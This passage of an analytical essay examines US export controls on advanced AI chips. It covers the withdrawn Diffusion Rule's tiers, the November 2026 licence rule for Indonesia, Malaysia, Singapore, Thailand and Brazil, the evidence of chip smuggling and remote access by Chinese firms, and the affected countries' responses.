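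The charge of unequal treatment also holds, though the rule did not divide countries simply into North and South. Tier 2 included Switzerland, Israel and 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. But no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia was in Tier 1.

Defenders say the division reflects the risk of diversion, and for some countries the evidence is good. CSIS reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The explanation is weak for Portugal and Switzerland, which the Carnegie Endowment considered low smuggling risks.

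The cap was also unequal per person, because it was the same for every Tier 2 country regardless of population. It allowed about one H100 for every 28 people in Estonia and one for every 28,000 in India. Some countries would still have gained from the rule. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, and the small-order exemption would have let many of them buy without one.

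That exemption is also the best reply to the charge about peaceful uses. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders fell below the limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. The Carnegie Endowment thought the limit was too generous, because a smuggler could set up several shell organisations and order 1,700 chips for each. It suggested a limit of about 300 instead. The rule also placed no new limits on using American AI models over the internet, or on models that anyone can download.

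The caps applied regardless of the buyer's purpose. Brookings noted that the same chips are also used for data analysis, graphics and other non-AI work. BIS openly meant to keep Tier 2 countries "short of the frontier". The Carnegie Endowment answered that the rule would mainly affect the few countries able to build major AI data centres. CSIS objected that telling countries they were never going to win is different from telling them "you are not allowed to try". A hospital or a weather office would have lost little under the rule, but a country that wanted to train a leading model at home, even for purely civilian use, would have had no way to show that it deserved an exception.

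The evidence of commercial advantage is more direct here than in the papers of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The White House wrote that it was essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". According to CSIS, data centre owners in Tier 2 borrow heavily and cannot leave their buildings empty while they wait for approval, so they would probably lease them to American cloud companies that already had approval. Brookings warned of a "cartel of privileged companies"; developing countries had also called the nuclear suppliers a cartel.

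The US government answered that a 2018 law treats technological leadership as part of national security. Simple protectionism also does not easily explain why the rule would have reduced Nvidia's sales or why the 7 per cent limit applied to American cloud companies. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over that limit. The rule favoured keeping AI computing in the United States and allied countries, which would have come at the expense of some American companies.

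BIS presented the rule as a gain in predictability. It published limits for three years and promised a public tally of how much of its cap each country had used. For a buyer in the Gulf, this was clearer than months of negotiation. But there were no figures for after 2027, licences normally lasted one year, and other buyers could use up the national cap first. Countries that had never needed a licence now had a cap. Four months later the government dropped the scheme, so companies that had spent that time preparing for it had wasted their effort.

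### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Two essays from South Asia compare the chip controls with nuclear policy. In one, *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Indian law student Shivam Kumar likens the tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because both divide the world into trusted and restricted states. Kumar objects that a Tier 2 country had no forum to contest its classification and no right to an explanation or an appeal.

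*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares American AI policy as a whole with "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology under US oversight. It cites the sanctions Pakistan later faced and concludes that the nuclear expertise was only "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction".

Both essays contain errors. *The Express Tribune* dates Eisenhower's speech to April 1953 instead of that December, which does not affect its argument. Kumar's errors are more serious. Kumar mentions that the rule had been withdrawn but still describes Tier 2 as if it were in force. The tiers were never enforced, so they cannot have rationed anyone's chips. Kumar also writes that licences were needed only above 50,000 chips. Sellers would in fact have needed one for any order above the small-order limit,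 and 50,000 was the point at which BIS would have started to refuse them.

The treaty comparison is weakest on promises. Article IV was part of a bargain, but no country gave up anything in exchange for access to AI chips, so a Tier 2 government could not accuse the United States of breaking a promise. Kumar relies instead on the equality of states and the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which is not a treaty. World Trade Organization rules limit some export restrictions, but they have a broad exception for national security, and no panel has ruled on AI chips.

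The Diffusion Rule was also the work of one government, whereas the nuclear suppliers act as a group. According to Kumar, Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which pushed the United States towards acting alone. Because Washington needed nobody's agreement, other countries had less protection than they have under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where a member that sympathises with a buyer can block a stricter rule. For the same reason, Washington could withdraw the rule by itself. In this respect "Atoms for Peace" is the better comparison, since it too was one country's offer, made on its own terms years before the treaty existed.

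The chip rule was stricter than the nuclear system in one way. A treaty member that puts all its nuclear material under inspection can build as many power reactors as it can afford. The Diffusion Rule capped what even an authorised company with excellent security could install in any one Tier 2 country, though several such companies could build there, each with its own allowance. Nuclear suppliers worried mostly about what the buyer would do, while much of the concern behind the Diffusion Rule was that chips would reach China through the buyer's country. Even a Tier 2 country with peaceful intentions would have faced limits because of what others might do on its territory.

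### Withdrawal before enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. CSIS had expected the new administration to keep and expand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials were told not to enforce the rule, and they never did. BIS planned to repeal it formally in a later regulation and promised a replacement.

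The US government thus accepted one of the critics' main points, that the ranking insulted its partners, because the insult was bad for American diplomacy. It did not concede that other countries had a right to the chips or a say in the controls. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, the main alternative for countries that could not buy American chips. Takshashila noted that the warning also applied to companies abroad, which could face criminal penalties.

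Takshashila welcomed the rule's withdrawal as good for India's strategic autonomy. It suggested that the technology minister's plan for an Indian-made AI chip by 2029 could be a response to American attempts at control, but thought rapid success highly unlikely because India relies on foreign software and machinery.

Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that repeal would leave the smuggling problem unsolved. After the US imposed controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling followed in Southeast Asia, and new controls there would probably push it to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Washington would then have to extend controls to one group of countries at a time.

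## The November 2026 licence rule for five countries

The Trump administration dropped the tiers in May 2025 and then negotiated access to AI chips one country at a time. The Gulf states did best. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each allowance came to 2.1 billion TPP, over two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole Tier 2 country.

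An executive order of July 2025 also created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of US companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, servers, models and applications with government support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued for such deals at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and that a country gains sovereignty by owning and using the best technology. His offer did not include a vote on the rules, which some governments wanted.

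India accepted it. In a joint trade statement that month, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including data-centre processors. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Neither document promised India a particular number of chips.

### What the rule requires

The replacement for the tiers came on 16 November 2026, as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the government has considered public comments. BIS did not write it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and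 the National Security Council did. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others to the list, which does not include India. Chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported to BIS every month. Sellers have needed licences for the Gulf states, Central Asia and other destinations since 2023.

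Chips for a data centre outside the United States need a separate licence if the data centre gives companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That equals about 760 H100s, 333 B200s or 200 GB300s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. An operator that has already bought its chips also needs a licence if it then takes on a large Chinese customer. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

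This second licence narrows a gap that BIS itself created. As the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Since 2023, Chinese companies had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even through foreign subsidiaries, and Quartz (2026) reported that BIS restated this requirement in May 2026. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Indonesian owner.

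BIS also removed most of the Diffusion Rule from its regulations, a year and a half after stopping officials from enforcing it. The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. On 3 December, Gonzalez (2026) described the controls for compliance officers in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*.

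### The evidence on diversion

The rule responds to two practices. Smugglers send chips to China in breach of US law, and data centre owners rent chips to Chinese users, which was generally legal until November. The country licence mainly addresses smuggling and the data centre licence addresses renting, so evidence of one practice does not automatically justify the licence aimed at the other.

There is public evidence of chip smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against four people, accusing them of sending 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and trying to send newer chips through Thailand. These criminal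 charges concern particular shipments and do not show what share of each country's chip imports ends up in China.

The largest suspicions concern Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that it sold Chinese companies remote access. Megaspeed denies breaking US export rules, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own checks had found no diversion at Megaspeed. If Megaspeed only rented out its chips, it may have done nothing illegal. BIS takes a stricter view of some past arrangements of this kind, but Morrison Foerster call BIS's legal assertions "contestable".

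In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. He resigned in November 2026 and returned to the post less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

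The best-known case in Indonesia involves rented chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. If each chip has the B200's rating, they total about 83 million TPP, seven times the new threshold. The arrangement was legal at the time. It would now require a data centre licence wherever the data centre was, so the case does little to explain why every Indonesian buyer needs a licence.

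The case against Brazil is the weakest. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, reports that BIS names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. That would be a concern about the future, and an awkward one for BIS, because the data centre licence exempts recommendation systems of the kind that select TikTok's videos. But TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also develops AI models, and officials may fear that it would use the site for them. US officials may also have classified intelligence about Brazil, but Brazilian buyers cannot contest it without seeing it.

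### Two data centres in Brazil

Suppose a Brazilian company and an American company's Brazilian subsidiary each order 1,000 GB300s (60 million TPP) for data centres near São Paulo. The table shows how the rule treats them.

| Use of the chips | Brazilian-owned company | US-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian customers only | Licence needed | No licence; monthly reports |
| More than 200 of the chips rented to a Chinese AI developer | Licence needed | Licence needed |
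| Recommendations for a Chinese online shop | Licence needed, because of the country | No licence; monthly reports |

The reports list the equipment, its computing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to the deal, according to Queiroz. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, notes that BIS considers licence applications one by one, with US national security in mind. The Brazilian company may well get its licence, but it cannot tell a bank or a customer when the chips will arrive, while its American competitor can order at once. This disadvantage matters more because Brazil had created an incentive programme, Redata, to attract data centre investment.

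The rule treats public buyers the same way. Brazil's science ministry plans to spend about a billion reais on AI computing at the LNCC, the national laboratory for scientific computing, and Queiroz expects the project could need thousands of advanced chips. BIS does not mention or block the project. But if the LNCC chooses American chips that the rule covers, the seller will need a licence even after Brazil has found the money and picked a supplier. Buying through an American manufacturer would not help, because the exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips. India was in a similar position with its Cray order in the 1980s.

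### The charges and the American answer

This rule best supports the charge of unequal treatment. It separates American companies from foreign ones, largely regardless of whether they come from the North or the South. A Japanese or German company building in Malaysia also needs a licence, although Japan and Germany were both in Tier 1 of the old system. Singapore is on the list even though it signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. A Brazilian university that wants H200s therefore faces, on paper, the same kind of review as a buyer in China, the country that the controls are meant to contain. The January change did not extend to more powerful chips.

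Washington can defend the exemption on practical grounds. It can demand records from an American parent company, fine it and prosecute its managers, but has less power over a foreign one. The monthly reports would also show where the exempt chips are. This is a reasonable argument for trusting Microsoft or Amazon, but a weaker one for trusting small companies, since prosecutors in the 2025 smuggling case accused two American citizens and said the group had used a Florida company as a front. To reward good record-keeping, Washington could have exempted any owner willing to file the reports and accept inspections.

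Critics cite the same exemption as evidence that the rule gives American companies a commercial advantage. The Brazilian software association ABES warned that the rule could raise costs and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones. The US government could reply that BIS has also made it harder for Nvidia to sell to everyone else, and that the data centre licence makes American cloud companies lose Chinese business. Both points are true and are evidence against simple protectionism as a motive, but they do not change the rule's effect on a Brazilian cloud company that competes with an exempt American one.

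The rule is both looser and tighter on peaceful uses than the Diffusion Rule it replaced. It has no national caps, so a country can in principle import any quantity of chips that BIS approves. But BIS has removed the exemption for small orders, which universities and hospitals could have used. According to Lucas, universities and research centres in Brazil may now face extra procedures. American officials can answer that requiring a licence is not the same as refusing one. Whether that satisfies researchers will depend on how long licences take and how many BIS refuses, and at the start of December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks.

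The charge of unpredictability has firmer support. BIS put the country licences into effect three days after releasing the text, with a 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit. It also narrowed companies' freedom to sell remote access, which they had relied on since 2009. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the Secretary can add countries, and Washington may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion or lower their export-control status. The summary does not set out what a listed country must do to come off the list. A long warning would have given smugglers and Chinese customers time to stock up, but this defence of the speed applies better to chips in transit through Malaysia than to a public laboratory in Brazil.

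As for exclusion from rule-making, governments can comment like anyone else, but only on a rule that already binds their companies. Even BIS had a limited role. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

### How the five governments responded

In their first official responses, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia spoke of compliance and review, and none accused Washington of discrimination. Singapore was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The country has a large trade in American technology to protect and had already begun prosecuting people over suspected diversion.

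Malaysia has the most at stake among the Southeast Asian countries because of its data centre boom. It had tried to meet American concerns in advance by taking on part of the enforcement itself. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin, or to tranship or move them through the country. Malaysia was still put on the list. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says the rule is likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. The owners of those data centres could therefore lose customers too.

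Brazil's first reaction was also cautious. *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported on 17 November that President Lula's government was assessing the impact, almost the same response Indian officials had given to the Diffusion Rule. Eight days later, *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) described rising tension between the Brazilian and US governments over the chip rule and American pressure on Brazil's farm exports. Facing both at once makes it easier for Brazilians to see the rule as another means of pressure in a trade dispute, although BIS gives only security reasons.

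Brazilians outside government spoke more freely, but they did not all blame Washington. ABES wanted the government and companies to raise their concerns jointly with the American authorities. The commentator Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, argued that Brazil had known its weaknesses and failed to guard against them. China's foreign ministry spoke of a "technological iron curtain", which was harsher language than Brazil, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia used in their first responses.

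Their restraint is weak evidence that they think the rule is fair. All of them need American chips, and the rule threatens trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. That gives their governments good reason to complain privately and ask for an exemption.

### Chinese chips and other alternatives

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious substitute for Nvidia's, but choosing them can be politically difficult, as Malaysia found. In May 2025, days after BIS issued its warning about Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of them for a national AI project. The ministry withdrew the statement within about a day.

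Supply is another obstacle. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Output has probably grown since then, but Chinese developers still want these chips for themselves. Buyers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's hardware. A government could run a modest national system on Huawei's Ascend chips if it accepted the risk of American penalties, but a commercial data centre seeking international customers would find that much harder.

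Designing chips at home does little to avoid the controls for now. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is for a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in countries that need licences, which now include the five, with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Brazilian or Malaysian start-up could therefore face American controls at a factory in Taiwan before it had sold any chips.

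Chinese AI models are a more realistic option. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download, adapt and run without asking an American company for access. A hospital network or a ministry can run one on far fewer chips than a developer needs to train a leading model, and may already own enough. This gives the five countries a choice of models, though they will still need chips as use grows.

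China also offers other countries a say in AI governance through the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and announced a year later with 29 founding members. For governments that object to being excluded from rules made in Washington, membership could address that complaint better than a comment period does. But the organisation cannot grant an American export licence, and 29 countries are about 15 per cent of the UN's membership. If China supplied most of the technology, members would still depend on a country with its own export controls.

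For most companies in the five countries, the easiest way to avoid the licence is to rent computing power from an American cloud provider that is exempt from it. They can start at once and do not have to buy hardware. However, the provider keeps the chips and must follow American rules about whom it may serve.
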